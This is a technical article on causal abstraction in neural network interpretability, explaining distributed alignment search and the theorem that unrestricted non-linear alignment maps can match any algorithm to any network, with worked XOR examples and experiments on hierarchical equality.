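# The non-linear representation dilemma: can causal explanations of neural networks be identified without assuming linearity?

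## What causal abstraction is and how researchers test for it

Causal abstraction explains what a neural network computes by relating it to a simpler algorithm. A researcher proposes an algorithm, matches its variables to parts of the network, and checks whether changing a variable in the algorithm has the same effect on the output as changing the matching part of the network. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) proved in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* that if any invertible function may be used for the matching, then under fairly mild assumptions any algorithm matches any network that solves the task, so a match is uninformative. Most researchers avoid this problem by allowing only linear functions, but the test may then miss real structure, because some networks appear to store information in forms that no linear function can isolate.

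### Networks, algorithms and interventions

Causal abstraction belongs to mechanistic interpretability, the field that tries to reverse-engineer the internal workings of trained networks. A network is a chain of functions, called layers, that each turn one list of numbers into another. The list that a layer produces for one input is a hidden state, and its entries are the activations of individual neurons. A hidden state has only two entries in one toy network discussed below and 768 in BERT, a widely studied language model. Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues point out in *Causal Abstraction* (2025) that we already know all the low-level causal facts about a network, since we can account for its every output in terms of vectors and weights. But such an account doesn't help a human reader understand the principles at work.

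A high-level algorithm is a candidate explanation of how a neural network computes its output. It is formalized as a small causal model, which is a directed graph whose nodes hold values, with a rule that computes each node from its parents. Some nodes hold the input, some hold the output, and those in between hold the results of intermediate steps.

The standard example is the hierarchical equality task. The input is four objects w, x, y and z, and the correct answer is True if both pairs are equal or both are unequal, in symbols (w = x) = (y = z). So the answer is True for (A, A, B, B) and (A, B, C, D), and False for (A, B, C, C). The obvious algorithm has two intermediate nodes, one for w = x and one for y = z, and compares them. Another computes only w = x as an intermediate step, and a third just stores w and does all the comparisons at the end. All three always give the right answer,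 so researchers can't tell from the outputs of a network that solves the task which of them, if any, it implements.

Researchers can tell them apart using interventions. Intervening on an algorithm means forcing a node to a chosen value and recomputing everything downstream of it. On the input (A, B, C, C), the obvious algorithm has False at its left node, True at its right node and False as its output. Forcing the left node to True changes the output to True. Researchers intervene on a network in the same way, by overwriting some activations and letting the later layers run as usual.

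Before interventions became common, researchers relied mostly on probes, which are separate classifiers trained to predict a variable, such as whether w = x, from the hidden state. A successful probe shows that the information is present, but Geiger and colleagues stress that it does not guarantee that the information plays any causal role. An arbitrarily powerful probe also measures only the mutual information between the hidden state and the variable, so if the hidden state still contains the whole input, such a probe can predict anything the input determines. Interventions seemed to solve these problems. If a researcher overwrites the part of the hidden state that supposedly holds w = x, and the output changes exactly as the algorithm predicts, then the later layers must depend on that part.

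### The definition

An algorithm is a causal abstraction of a network when interventions on the network and the corresponding interventions on the algorithm have matching effects. Most of the difficulty is in determining which interventions correspond.

The formal theory of causal abstraction grew out of a 2017 definition that was too loose, a problem identified before the theory was applied to neural networks. Rubenstein and colleagues had proposed a relation between causal models in which a researcher supplies two maps, one from low-level states to high-level states and another from low-level interventions to high-level interventions. *Abstracting Causal Models* (Beckers and Halpern, 2018) showed that the freedom to choose these maps lets quite different models count as transformations of each other. For example, suppose that X₂ copies X₁ in one model, and that X₁ and X₂ are independent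 in another. If the first model allows only interventions on X₁, and the second allows only interventions that set both variables to the same value, a researcher can pair these interventions and leave the states unchanged. Each model then counts as a transformation of the other, although only the first contains a causal link between the variables.

Beckers and Halpern's remedy was to let the map between states settle the map between interventions. Write τ for the abstraction map, which takes a complete state of the network (every activation in every layer) to a complete state of the algorithm (a value for every node). An intervention on the network fixes some activations and leaves open a set of possible states. Apply τ to all of them. If the result is exactly the set of algorithm states in which certain nodes have certain values, then the network intervention corresponds to forcing those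 nodes to those values. Otherwise it corresponds to nothing. Write ω(i) for the counterpart of a network intervention i. Abstraction then requires, for every input x and every permitted intervention i,

τ(N_i(x)) = A_ω(i)(τ(x)),

where N_i(x) is the state of the network on input x under intervention i, and A_ω(i) is the algorithm under the corresponding intervention. One can run the network and then translate, or translate and then run the algorithm, and the result must be the same. The map τ must also be surjective, which means that every state of the algorithm has some counterpart in the network. If all interventions on the algorithm have counterparts, Beckers and Halpern speak of a strong abstraction.

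Even a strong abstraction may be hard to interpret, because τ can mix all the activations to compute each node. Constructive abstraction rules this out. It requires dividing the low-level variables into non-overlapping groups, one for each high-level variable and possibly one left over, so that each high-level value depends only on its own group. Beckers and Halpern give the example of 99 voters in three blocs of 33, where the high-level model tracks only each bloc's total vote. Fixing all 33 votes in a bloc corresponds to fixing its total, but fixing one person's vote corresponds to no high-level intervention. They conjectured that strong abstractions are always constructive, perhaps given a few minor technical conditions, but *Causal Abstractions, Categorically Unified* (2025) offers examples of strong abstractions that are not.

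For a neural network, the low-level variables are neurons, so a constructive abstraction assigns a separate set of neurons to each node of the algorithm. Geiger and colleagues built a network by hand that has such an abstraction. Four of the eight neurons in its first hidden layer encode the left equality, and the other four encode the right. With three possible objects, there are 81 inputs. Geiger and colleagues checked by computer that the network and the algorithm agree under every permitted intervention, including those that set both nodes at once using values from two further inputs (81³, or 531,441 combinations).

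### Variables spread across neurons

Trained networks seldom have so tidy a layout. Often one neuron takes part in representing several concepts and each concept involves many neurons. Geiger, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations*, illustrate the difficulty with a network small enough to work through by hand. It computes "p and q" from two inputs coded as 0 or 1. The hidden state has two entries, which are the two inputs rotated by 20°:

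h₁ = 0.94p − 0.34q and h₂ = 0.34p + 0.94q.

The output is True if h₁ + h₂ − 1.8 is above zero, and this gives the right answer for all four inputs.

Suppose that h₁ stands for p and h₂ for q. We can test this with an interchange intervention, which replaces part of the hidden state on a base input with the value the same part has on a source input. Here the base is p = 0, q = 1, the source is p = 1, q = 1, and we replace h₁. The algorithm, given p from the source and q from the base, outputs True. The network computes 0.60 + 0.94 − 1.8 = −0.26, which is False, so the proposed match fails. (With p = 1, q = 0 as the source, the same swap happens to give the right answer, which is one reason to test many pairs.) If we undo the rotation first, one entry is exactly p and the other exactly q. When we swap the entry for p and rotate back, the network outputs True, matching the algorithm. The algorithm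 therefore describes the network correctly, and the first test failed only because of the choice of coordinates.

Distributed abstraction generalises this step. An alignment map φ is an invertible function that re-expresses a hidden state in new coordinates, some of which the researcher assigns to the algorithm's variables. The algorithm is a distributed abstraction of the network if the conditions for a constructive abstraction hold with groups of these new coordinates in place of groups of neurons. To perform an interchange intervention, the researcher applies φ to the hidden states for the base and the source, copies the chosen coordinates from source to base, and applies the inverse of φ to return to ordinary activations.

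If φ is an orthogonal matrix Q (a rotation, possibly with a reflection), it is a linear alignment map and the whole operation reduces to one line. Let S be the diagonal matrix with 1 for each coordinate to copy and 0 elsewhere. The new hidden state is Qᵀ[(I − S)Q h_base + S Q h_source], which simplifies to

h′ = h_base + P(h_source − h_base), with P = QᵀSQ.

P is the projection onto the linear subspace assigned to the variable. The intervention takes the difference between the two hidden states, keeps the part that lies in the subspace, and adds it to the base. The part of the base at right angles to the subspace does not change. A non-linear alignment map has no such formula, and the distance and direction the hidden state moves may depend on where both states lie. The triviality proof relies on this extra freedom.

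A hidden state is a list of real numbers, and nobody can test every value it might take, so in practice researchers intervene only with values that real inputs can produce. Geiger and colleagues define the map from a group of activations to a node only for activations that some input produces. The map assigns those activations the value that the algorithm's node has on the same input. If two inputs produce identical activations in the group but different values at the node, no such map exists and the proposed match is wrong. Sutter and colleagues call interventions input-restricted when they use only values produced by inputs or by earlier interventions of the same kind. They state their theorem for the version of causal abstraction that uses these interventions, because it is the one practitioners use.

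The restriction applies to each swapped piece separately, so combining a piece from the base with one from the source may create a hidden state that no ordinary input produces. Such intervention-only states are a legitimate part of the test, but the network's performance on its task does not constrain what it does in them.

### Distributed alignment search

The definitions leave open how to find φ. Earlier work tried out groups of neurons by brute force. Distributed alignment search (DAS), which Geiger and colleagues introduced in the 2023 paper, finds the alignment map by gradient descent. In outline:

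1. The researcher chooses a high-level algorithm and a layer of the trained network.
2. The researcher decides which of the new coordinates will belong to which variable. In a layer of 16 neurons, the first eight might go to w = x and the other eight to y = z. This assignment stays fixed, and only the meaning of the coordinates changes as φ changes.
3. A program samples a base input and one or more source inputs, runs the algorithm on the base with the chosen nodes forced to their source values, and records the output. This is the target.
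4. The program performs the corresponding interchange intervention on the network, using the current φ.
5. Gradient descent adjusts φ to make the network's output under intervention closer to the target, with cross-entropy as the measure of error. The weights of the network do not change, and neither does the algorithm.
6. After training, the researcher measures interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) on pairs of inputs that played no part in the training. IIA is the share of interchange interventions after which the network outputs what the algorithm predicts.

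An IIA of 100% over all permitted interventions would mean that the outputs agree exactly, and anything lower indicates partial agreement. In a balanced two-way task such as hierarchical equality, guessing gives an IIA of about 50%. If the base and source inputs are the same, a swap changes nothing and IIA reduces to ordinary accuracy.

DAS compares only final outputs, so it does not directly check whether the chosen coordinates take the values that the algorithm assigns to its nodes. Sutter and colleagues note that researchers treat a φ with low error as sufficient evidence that the rest of the abstraction map exists.

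With rotations, the method gave clear results on hierarchical equality. Geiger and colleagues trained a three-layer network with 16 neurons per layer and tested three algorithms against it. With eight coordinates per variable, the algorithm that computes both equalities reached an IIA of 1.00 in the first layer, 0.57 in the second and 0.50 in the third. In the first layer, the best match found by brute-force search over groups of neurons scored 0.60, and the neuron-by-neuron match closest to the learned rotation scored 0.73. The algorithm that only stores w never scored above 0.53 in this setting. These figures somewhat overstate the fit, because they come from the data used to train the rotation and are the best of three runs. Still, the test seems to work as one would hope, since it distinguishes an algorithm that fits from one that does not and shows where in the network the fitting one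 is located.

In the same paper, Geiger and colleagues ran DAS on networks with random weights, which cannot do the task, as a control. IIA did not exceed chance in small networks, but it did when the hidden layer was orders of magnitude larger than the 16-dimensional input, because a large random network contains many accidental mechanisms that a rotation can find. They treated the control as a check that DAS cannot build new behaviour out of random structure. But the rise in IIA with network size suggests that a high IIA reflects both the network and the amount of freedom in the search.

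### Three assumptions about encoding

How much freedom the search should have depends on how networks store information. An encoding assumption is what researchers assume about this before the analysis begins. Sutter and colleagues distinguish three hypotheses, each with its own class of alignment maps.

| Hypothesis | Where a variable's value lies | Alignment map |
|---|---|---|
| Privileged bases | In a set of individual neurons | The identity, φ(h) = h, plus a search for the right neurons |
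| Linear representation | In a linear subspace, that is, along certain directions that may cut across many neurons | An orthogonal matrix, φ(h) = Qh |
| Non-linear representation | Possibly in a curved region of any shape | Any invertible function, in practice an invertible neural network |

Each row of the table includes the one above it as a special case, because a set of neurons spans a linear subspace and an orthogonal matrix is one kind of invertible function. The best achievable IIA can therefore only stay the same or rise from one row to the next, whatever the network is doing. A higher score from a more flexible map is not by itself evidence that the map's assumption is true.

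Researchers have moved down the table over time. *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks* (2021) used the constructive definition. Sutter and colleagues point out that the early methods implicitly relied on privileged bases, whereas DAS with rotations relies on linearity. The definition of causal abstraction requires neither. Geiger and colleagues (2025) consider linearity too restrictive to build into the theory. They prefer to allow any decomposition of a network into separate features and treat its usefulness as a hypothesis that experiments can refute. This position is attractive if experiments can refute such hypotheses, but the triviality theorem puts that in doubt for unrestricted maps.

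### Identifiability

An explanation is identifiable if the evidence and the stated assumptions fix it, either uniquely or up to a stated equivalence. The equivalence matters even in the simplest case. Suppose DAS has found a rotation that assigns eight coordinates to w = x. Rotating those eight among themselves leaves the projection P unchanged, so every interchange intervention has the same result. At best the method can identify the subspace. The individual axes within it are arbitrary, which is harmless as long as nobody interprets them.

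More harmful failures come in two kinds, which are easy to confuse. In the first, many algorithms fit the same network, so we do not know what it computes. In the second, one algorithm fits many places in the network, so we do not know which part to monitor or edit. Méloux and colleagues, in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025), counted both in small networks built around logic gates such as AND and XOR. Starting from the network, they counted the circuits (subsets of its parts) that could account for its behaviour and the interpretations each circuit admits. Starting from the algorithm, they counted the algorithms that fit and the ways to map each one onto the network. Sutter and colleagues cite the work as showing that many algorithms can align with a single network.

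Multiple fits do not always conflict. An algorithm that computes only w = x as an intermediate step is a coarser version of the one that computes both equalities, because it omits a node. If the detailed version is an exact abstraction, so is the coarse one. A variable may also persist through several layers, so finding it in each of them is not a conflict. A conflict arises when two algorithms require the same part of the network to hold incompatible information, or when two different subspaces of one layer seem to play the same role.

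In 2023, Geiger and colleagues found two conflicting accounts of the same network using linear maps. They took a BERT model trained to judge whether one sentence entails another, where the two sentences differ by a single word and may contain a negation. An algorithm with one variable for negation and one for the relation between the two words (whether "dog" entails "mammal", for instance) reached an IIA of 1.00 at the ninth layer. It looked as though the network had computed the relation. But a further rotation split the relation's subspace into two parts, one for the identity of each word, with an IIA of up to 0.98. They described the supposed relation as a data structure holding two words. The same check on the equality network gave 0.51, about chance, so the relation in that network did not break down into the objects. The first algorithm's perfect score on the BERT model had not ruled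 out a rather different account of the same subspace, which the researchers found only by testing a second, more specific hypothesis.

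## The proof that any algorithm can be matched to any network

Geiger and colleagues found two conflicting accounts of one BERT layer even though they searched only over rotations. If the alignment map can be any invertible function, almost nothing limits the number of accounts. Sutter and colleagues prove that, under five assumptions, any high-level algorithm for a task is a causal abstraction of any neural network that solves the task. The theorem applies to input-restricted interventions, the kind DAS uses.

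The five assumptions are:

1. The inputs are countable, meaning that one could write them all in a list, even if the list never ended.
2. No two inputs produce the same hidden state at any layer. Mathematicians call a function with this property injective.
3. Every output is reachable from every layer. For each possible output, there is some hidden state at that layer from which the later layers produce it, with no tie. No input needs to produce that hidden state.
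4. The network has room for the algorithm. Each node can have a neuron to itself, the neurons come in an order that respects the order of the nodes, and every layer has at least one neuron to spare.
5. The network gives the correct answer on every input.

### How the proof works

The proof is easiest to follow when all the algorithm's intermediate nodes sit in one layer. Sutter and colleagues need an invertible map φ for that layer such that every swap of coordinates has the effect the algorithm predicts. They choose φ so that any two hidden states produced by real inputs differ in every new coordinate. This is possible because there are countably many such states, while each coordinate can take uncountably many real values. Each coordinate alone therefore identifies the whole input.

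That is far more information than a node needs. If a node is supposed to hold w = x, its coordinate now encodes w, x, y and z together. But the definition of abstraction requires only that the coordinate determine the node's value, which it does because the input determines that value. Without an intervention, applying φ and then its inverse changes nothing, and the network and the algorithm both give the right answer.

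After a swap, the node's coordinate comes from the source input, while the spare coordinate still comes from the base. If source and base are different inputs, the two coordinates encode different inputs, which never happens in an ordinary hidden state. Every such swap therefore produces an intervention-only state, and what φ does on such states is still unspecified.

The rest of the proof uses this freedom. The mixed codes identify the inputs used in the swap, and these determine what the algorithm would output. Since that output is reachable, some hidden state leads to it. The network is continuous and there is no tie, so every state in a small enough ball around that hidden state leads to the same output. The inverse of φ can send the mixed codes to any unused state in that ball. There is always an unused state left, because the swaps and the ordinary hidden states are both countable,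 and removing countably many points from a ball leaves uncountably many.

So far, φ covers only a countable set of points. To extend it to the whole space, Sutter and colleagues move the points whose positions were taken into the positions left vacant, and leave every other point fixed.

If the nodes are in several layers, the proof repeats this construction layer by layer. At each layer, it must show that the coordinates for the nodes determine their values, that the rest of the network produces the algorithm's output, and that the spare coordinates determine the values of all earlier nodes, including any that the researcher has changed. The last condition is the reason for assuming spare neurons, because the spare coordinates still determine the earlier values even if the researcher swaps every coordinate that belongs to a node.

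This part of the proof seems to need more than the assumptions provide. After a swap at one layer, the next layer must keep the resulting states distinct, or information about the swap is lost. Some of these states arise only through interventions, but the assumption that hidden states stay distinct covers only those that ordinary inputs produce. The gap can probably be closed for many networks, because each swap has uncountably many possible destinations and one can look for some that stay distinct in later layers. This may fail if a later layer maps whole regions to a single point, as layers of ReLU units (which output zero for every negative input) sometimes do. The problem doesn't arise for algorithms whose nodes are all in one layer, and DAS usually tests one layer at a time.

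### A worked example

A very small network is enough to show the whole construction. Its inputs are two bits, a and b, and its task is to compute their XOR, which is 1 if the bits differ and 0 if they are the same. The hidden state has two entries, (s, 0), where s is −1 for input 00, −2 for 11, 1 for 01 and 2 for 10. The network outputs 1 if the first entry is positive and 0 otherwise.

Here are two explanations of this network. Algorithm A stores a and then computes a XOR b. Algorithm B computes a XOR b first and stores the result. Both are always right on ordinary inputs, but they predict different outputs when we replace the base's stored value with the source's. A predicts the XOR of the source's a and the base's b, while B predicts the source's answer. The table gives A's prediction followed by B's.

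| Source | Base 00 | Base 11 | Base 01 | Base 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 00 | 0, 0 | 1, 0 | 1, 0 | 0, 0 |
| 11 | 1, 0 | 0, 0 | 0, 0 | 1, 0 |
| 01 | 0, 1 | 1, 1 | 1, 1 | 0, 1 |
| 10 | 1, 1 | 0, 1 | 0, 1 | 1, 1 |

We number the inputs 1 to 4 in the order of the table and define φ to map the hidden state for input i to (i, i). The first coordinate belongs to the stored variable, and the second is spare. Swapping source i into base j replaces the first coordinate of (j, j) with i, which gives (i, j). In four of the 16 combinations, the source and base are the same, so nothing changes. The other 12 produce intervention-only states, which we can place wherever we like.

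To match A, we let the inverse of φ send (i, j) to (1, 10i + j) if A predicts 1, and to (−1, 10i + j) if A predicts 0. For example, source 11 and base 00 give (2, 1). A takes a = 1 from the source and b = 0 from the base, so it predicts 1, and (2, 1) goes to (1, 21). The first entry is positive, so the network also outputs 1. The second entry doesn't affect the output and only keeps the 12 states distinct from one another and from the four that inputs produce. To match B, we apply the same rule with B's predictions, and (2, 1) goes to (−1, 21). In each case, φ exchanges 16 pairs of points and leaves the rest of the plane unchanged. Both algorithms reach an IIA of 16 out of 16, although they disagree on 8 of the 12 genuine swaps.

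We can set each of the 12 outputs separately, so 2¹² = 4,096 patterns of results are possible. Each pattern is what some algorithm predicts, such as one that stores the whole input and then looks up the output in a table. If all 4,096 candidates would pass a test, passing it is no reason to prefer any of them. Just as an arbitrarily powerful probe can predict anything the input determines, an unrestricted alignment map can make the network output anything that the source and base together determine.

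The maps for A and B are identical on the four hidden states that the network produces without intervention. They differ only in where they put the eight states that occur only under intervention, so no amount of data on the network's ordinary behaviour can help us choose between the two maps.

The trick still works if the first coordinate holds only one bit instead of the whole input. Suppose it holds a, and the second coordinate holds the number of the input. The hidden states for 00, 11, 01 and 10 become (0, 1), (1, 2), (0, 3) and (1, 4). A swap that doesn't change a has no effect, as A predicts. A swap that changes a leads to one of four new states, (1, 1), (0, 2), (1, 3) or (0, 4), which we can again place to suit A. The same approach works for B if the first coordinate holds the answer instead. Both algorithms still score 16 out of 16, because the second coordinate identifies the base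 and we can still choose where to place the new states.

### The same network under a linear map

An orthogonal matrix leaves no such freedom. Under a linear alignment map, the hidden state after a swap is h_base + P(h_source − h_base), where P projects onto the line assigned to the variable. If this line is at an angle θ to the first axis, the first entry after the swap is

w·s_source + (1 − w)·s_base, with w = cos²θ.

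So w lies between 0 and 1. Since the network does not use the second entry, w alone determines all 16 results. Apart from the exact boundary values, there are only four patterns of results.

| Value of w | Algorithm A, correct of 16 | Algorithm B, correct of 16 |
|---|---|---|
| Below 1/3 | 8 | 8 |
| Between 1/3 and 1/2 | 10 | 10 |
| Between 1/2 and 2/3 | 6 | 14 |
| Above 2/3 | 8 | 16 |

B reaches a perfect score for any w above 2/3. The simplest choice is w = 1, which copies the first entry from the source. A never does better than 10.

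The earlier example of base 00 and source 11 shows why. A predicts 1, but the first entry after the swap is −2w − (1 − w) = −1 − w, which is negative for every w between 0 and 1, so the network outputs 0. Both inputs have the answer 0 and a negative s, and a weighted average of two negative numbers is always negative. Swapping in the other direction fails for the same reason. Both swaps between 01 and 10 also fail, because A predicts 0 but a weighted average of two positive numbers is always positive. A is therefore wrong on at least four combinations. It also gets at least two others wrong, because source 00 with base 10 and source 01 with base 11 need w to be about 2/3 or more, while four other combinations need it to be no more than 1/2. If we allow any invertible matrix, not just orthogonal ones, w can be any real number, but A's best score is still 10.

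The linear test thus distinguishes correctly between the algorithms, since the later part of this network depends only on the sign of s, which is the answer that B stores. The test works here because the network stores that answer along a straight line. If a network stored a variable along a curve and used it, a linear test could reject a correct algorithm.

### How plausible the assumptions are

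Text and images both satisfy the assumption of countable inputs. A text is a finite string of tokens, the word fragments that language models process, and an image of a given size has finitely many pixels, each with finitely many possible values. The assumption fails for real-valued inputs, as in Sutter and colleagues' version of hierarchical equality, where each object consists of four numbers between −0.5 and 0.5. But computers store numbers to finite precision, so on a computer even this task has finitely many possible inputs.

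Finite precision also creates a problem for the proof, though, because a coordinate can hold only a limited amount of information. A 32-bit number has about 4.3 billion possible values, too few to give each three-token prompt from a vocabulary of 50,000 its own code. Several coordinates together could do so, and a single coordinate is enough for the few million inputs in a typical experiment. The theorem is about idealised networks with exact real numbers, but the limits of real hardware do little to prevent the same matching in practice.

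The theorem doesn't cover every algorithm, because it assumes the network has room for the algorithm. If each node in a chain depends on the one before, each needs a later layer than its predecessor, so the chain can't have more steps than the network has layers. This assumption is mild, since most algorithms that researchers propose have only a handful of nodes and so aren't excluded.

The proof assumes that the network is always correct. Nearly every language model makes mistakes, and a single mistake rules out an exact abstraction. But the construction barely depends on this assumption. Suppose that the XOR network gave the wrong answer for one of its four inputs. A and B would each still match the network on 15 of the 16 combinations of source and base, because the network's ordinary answers matter only when source and base are the same. With 1,000 inputs, they are the same in only 1,000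 of the million combinations. So a network that got every answer wrong could still reach an IIA of 99.9%, provided that it kept its inputs distinct and could produce every output. This may partly explain why trained maps can score highly on networks that cannot do the task.

In most cases, the assumption about reachable outputs follows from correctness. If an output is the right answer to some input, a network that solves the task must produce it from that input's hidden states at every layer. Only outputs that the algorithm gives solely under intervention need a separate argument. Sutter and colleagues mention the softmax bottleneck as a possible obstacle. A language model's vocabulary has many more tokens than its hidden state has dimensions, so some tokens may never be the most probable, whatever the hidden state. They cite evidence that nearly all tokens are reachable in practice. The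 earlier layers of a transformer, the architecture behind most current language models, are unlikely to be an obstacle. In *On Surjectivity of Neural Networks*, Jiang and Haghtalab (2025) prove that a layer of the form x + f(LN(x)) can produce any vector, where LN is a standard rescaling step called layer normalisation and f is any continuous function.

### Whether networks keep inputs distinct

The assumption that no two inputs share a hidden state looks the most doubtful, because several common components discard information. A ReLU unit outputs zero for every negative input, and layer normalisation gives the same result for many different vectors.

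Sutter and colleagues nevertheless prove that a transformer with random initial weights keeps all its inputs distinct, with probability one. Suppose two different inputs could first reach the same hidden state at some layer. If all the weights are fixed except one that affects the two states differently, the states coincide only if that weight takes one exact value, which has probability zero under a continuous distribution. The inputs are countable, so the pairs of inputs are too, and countably many events of probability zero have a combined probability of zero.

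That proof treats the hidden states at all token positions as one large vector, and it does not cover networks after training. Training might in principle push the weights towards values at which different inputs produce the same hidden states. *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible* (Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues, 2025) addresses this for transformers that process text from left to right, with a finite vocabulary, a maximum prompt length and smooth activation functions such as GELU. It proves that after any finite number of gradient descent steps, with step sizes between 0 and 1, different prompts almost surely have different hidden states at the last token.

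Nikolaou and colleagues first take two prompts and treat the squared distance between their final hidden states as a function of the network's weights. This function is real-analytic, which means that near every point it equals a convergent power series. A real-analytic function is either zero everywhere or zero only on a set with no volume. They describe weights that give the two prompts different final hidden states, so the function isn't zero everywhere, and random initial weights have zero probability of making it zero. They then show that a step of gradient descent is also a real-analytic function, from old weights to new ones, and that it cannot map a region with volume to a set without volume. So the probability that the two prompts have the same final hidden state is still zero after each step, even when each step uses only a batch of the training data.

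Distinctness at the last token is a stronger condition than the triviality proof requires. If two prompts had identical hidden states at every position in some earlier layer, their last hidden states would also be identical, because the last hidden state depends on the input only through those earlier states.

Nikolaou and colleagues also searched for collisions in six trained language models. They sampled 100,000 prompts from text and code, compared about 5 billion pairs and found none. In Llama-3.1-8B, the closest pair of prompts was 0.001 apart at the first layer and 0.129 apart at the middle one, well above the 0.000001 threshold for a collision. In a harsher test, they took the 10 prompts whose hidden states were closest together and extended each with every token in the vocabulary. This gave more than 343 billion pairs per model, and they found no collisions in GPT-2 Small or Gemma3-1B.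 Their algorithm could also reconstruct a prompt from GPT-2 Small's hidden states at all token positions in a single layer. It recovered every token of 100 prompts, each 20 tokens long, in an average of 28 seconds per prompt.

The result covers plain gradient descent, whereas developers usually train language models with more elaborate optimisers such as Adam. It doesn't cover ReLU, which has a corner at zero, or networks whose weights have been rounded to a few bits to save memory. Someone could also create a collision deliberately, for instance by giving two tokens the same initial vector. In practice rounding seems harmless. Nikolaou and colleagues found no collisions in models with weights rounded to 4 or 8 bits, and *Transformer Injectivity & Geometric Robustness* (2025) reports none in Llama-3 and Qwen models with activations rounded to 8 bits. In *Parasite Features* (2026), a follow-up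 to the triviality paper, Sutter, Yao and colleagues assume that transformers are injective.

There is no such theorem for the small feed-forward network that Sutter and colleagues trained on hierarchical equality, but they ran 1,280,000 random inputs through it, repeated this with ten random seeds, and found no two inputs that shared a hidden state. The nearest inputs in a sample were about 0.085 apart, but by the third layer the nearest hidden states were only 0.00033 apart. These belonged to inputs with the same values for both equalities. When inputs differed in at least one equality, their hidden states stayed at least 0.015 apart on average across the seeds. The network had kept the details that don't matter for the task, but as very small differences. The proof works however small these differences are, but a map that has to learn them by gradient descent may well fail.

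### What the theorem leaves open

The theorem guarantees that a suitable map exists, but gives no reason to think that gradient descent would find it or that a neural network of reasonable size could represent it. To construct φ for the XOR network, we had to know the algorithm's output for every pair of inputs and which hidden states would make the network produce that output. The map contains a complete record of the algorithm's behaviour and uses it to make the network match the algorithm on each swap. Sutter and colleagues call this a form of extreme overfitting. They also point out that the proof doesn't show that a map learned from limited data would work on new inputs.

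Philosophers have long argued over whether almost any physical system can count as performing almost any computation, and *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) treats the theorem as a new result in this debate. It also notes that Sutter and colleagues could not learn some of the required interventions, even with reversible networks of many layers. Many of the maps that exist may therefore be impossible to find in practice.

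Requiring φ to be smooth would rule out the map used in the proof. That map leaves almost every point where it is but moves a countable set of points to unrelated places, so two neighbouring hidden states can end up far apart. The alignment maps that researchers train, by contrast, are continuous.

But smoothness alone does not help on finite data. In a space of two or more dimensions, a smooth invertible map with a smooth inverse can carry any finite set of points to any other set of the same size, in any order. To prove this, suppose we have n points in the plane and a different target for each.

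1. Rotate the points, if necessary, so that no two have the same first coordinate. Do the same for the targets.
2. Apply a map of the form (x, y) → (x, y + g(x)), which slides each vertical line up or down by its own amount. The first coordinates all differ, so some polynomial g gives the points the second coordinates 1, 2, and so on up to n.
3. Apply a map of the form (x, y) → (x + k(y), y), which slides horizontal lines. The second coordinates now all differ, so some polynomial k gives every point the first coordinate of its target.
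4. Slide the vertical lines once more to give every point the second coordinate of its target. This is possible because the first coordinates of the targets all differ.
5. Undo the rotation of the targets.

Each step is smooth, and so is its inverse, because we undo a slide by subtracting what we added. In higher dimensions, the vertical slides adjust all the coordinates except the first, and the argument is otherwise the same. The argument fails only on a line, where a continuous invertible function must preserve or reverse the order of the points.

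In the XOR example, φ has to map 16 points in the plane (the four hidden states and the 12 places we chose for swaps) to the 16 codes. A smooth map can do this for A, B and each of the other patterns, so all 4,096 algorithms still pass. Sutter and colleagues use trainable maps called reversible residual networks, which are built from similar slides, in which a function of one half of the coordinates shifts the other half.

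Every experiment involves finitely many inputs and therefore finitely many swaps. This holds even if we include every possible prompt to a language model up to some maximum length, since the vocabulary is finite. If we fix the prompt length, so that all hidden states have the same number of entries, and place the algorithm's nodes in one layer, then under the theorem's assumptions some smooth map passes every possible interchange intervention.

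These maps can swing wildly between the points they fit. A polynomial through 16 points, for example, can have degree 15, so it could send a hidden state slightly different from those in the test almost anywhere. To exclude such maps, a researcher would have to limit how steep or complicated φ can be, or check it on inputs that weren't used to choose it.

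## Experiments with non-linear alignment maps

Sutter and colleagues also tested how closely alignment maps of limited size, trained on limited data, can match algorithms to networks. They repeated the original DAS experiments with more flexible maps, then ran experiments on language models. Both sets of experiments included networks that could not do the task.

### The three maps

Sutter and colleagues compared three kinds of map, one for each encoding assumption. For the identity map, a greedy search gives each variable one more neuron at each step, choosing the neurons that reduce the error most. The linear map is an orthogonal matrix.

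The non-linear map is a reversible residual network, or RevNet. Each of its layers splits the hidden state into two halves, a and b, and computes

a′ = a + F(b) and b′ = b + G(a′),

where F and G are small neural networks. Subtraction undoes the layer exactly, since b = b′ − G(a′) and a = a′ − F(b). A RevNet is therefore always invertible, however complicated F and G are, and a researcher can make it more flexible by adding layers or by widening F and G.

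### Hierarchical equality

The network for this task had three layers of 16 neurons and gave the right answer on more than 99% of inputs. Sutter and colleagues tested the same three algorithms as Geiger and colleagues. For each algorithm, they trained the maps on 1,280,000 interventions and measured IIA on 10,000 others. For the algorithm that computes both equalities, a third of the interventions replaced the left equality, a third the right, and a third both. The main RevNet had ten layers of width 16.

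The identity map generally did worst. The linear map gave the same pattern as in the original study, with IIA falling substantially in the third layer, both for the algorithm that computes both equalities and for the one that computes only the left equality. With the RevNet, IIA was close to its maximum in every layer, including the third.

Researchers use such differences between layers to work out where a network stores a variable. *PLOT* (2026), which proposes a faster way to search for the right location, describes the whole task of interpretation as causal localisation. If every layer scores almost equally well, researchers can no longer use the scores to locate the variable.

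The linear map's fall in the third layer has a simple mathematical cause. As Sutter and colleagues define the network, its answer depends only on whether a weighted sum of the third layer's activations exceeds a threshold. After a swap under a linear map, this sum is f(base) + g(source), where f depends only on the base input and g only on the source. Suppose that we swap the left equality. The algorithm then predicts True if the source's left equality has the same value as the base's right equality. Take two bases, b₁ and b₀, whose right equality is True and False respectively, and two sources, s₁ and s₀, whose left equality is True and False. If we include the threshold in f, the four predictions require

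f(b₁) + g(s₁) > 0 and f(b₀) + g(s₀) > 0,

f(b₁) + g(s₀) < 0 and f(b₀) + g(s₁) < 0.

Adding the two inequalities in the first line shows that the sum of all four terms is positive, but adding the two in the second line shows that the same sum is negative. At least one of the four predictions must fail, so IIA cannot exceed 75% on balanced data, whatever the network has learned. This holds for any invertible matrix, including the non-orthogonal ones that *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) allows.

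The argument also helps us interpret the RevNet's high score. A weighted sum cannot compare two equalities, so a network that solves the task must have compared them by the third layer. If an intervention there still gives the results the algorithm predicts, the inverse of the alignment map must be doing the comparison. The high score is therefore weak evidence of how the network itself reaches its answer.

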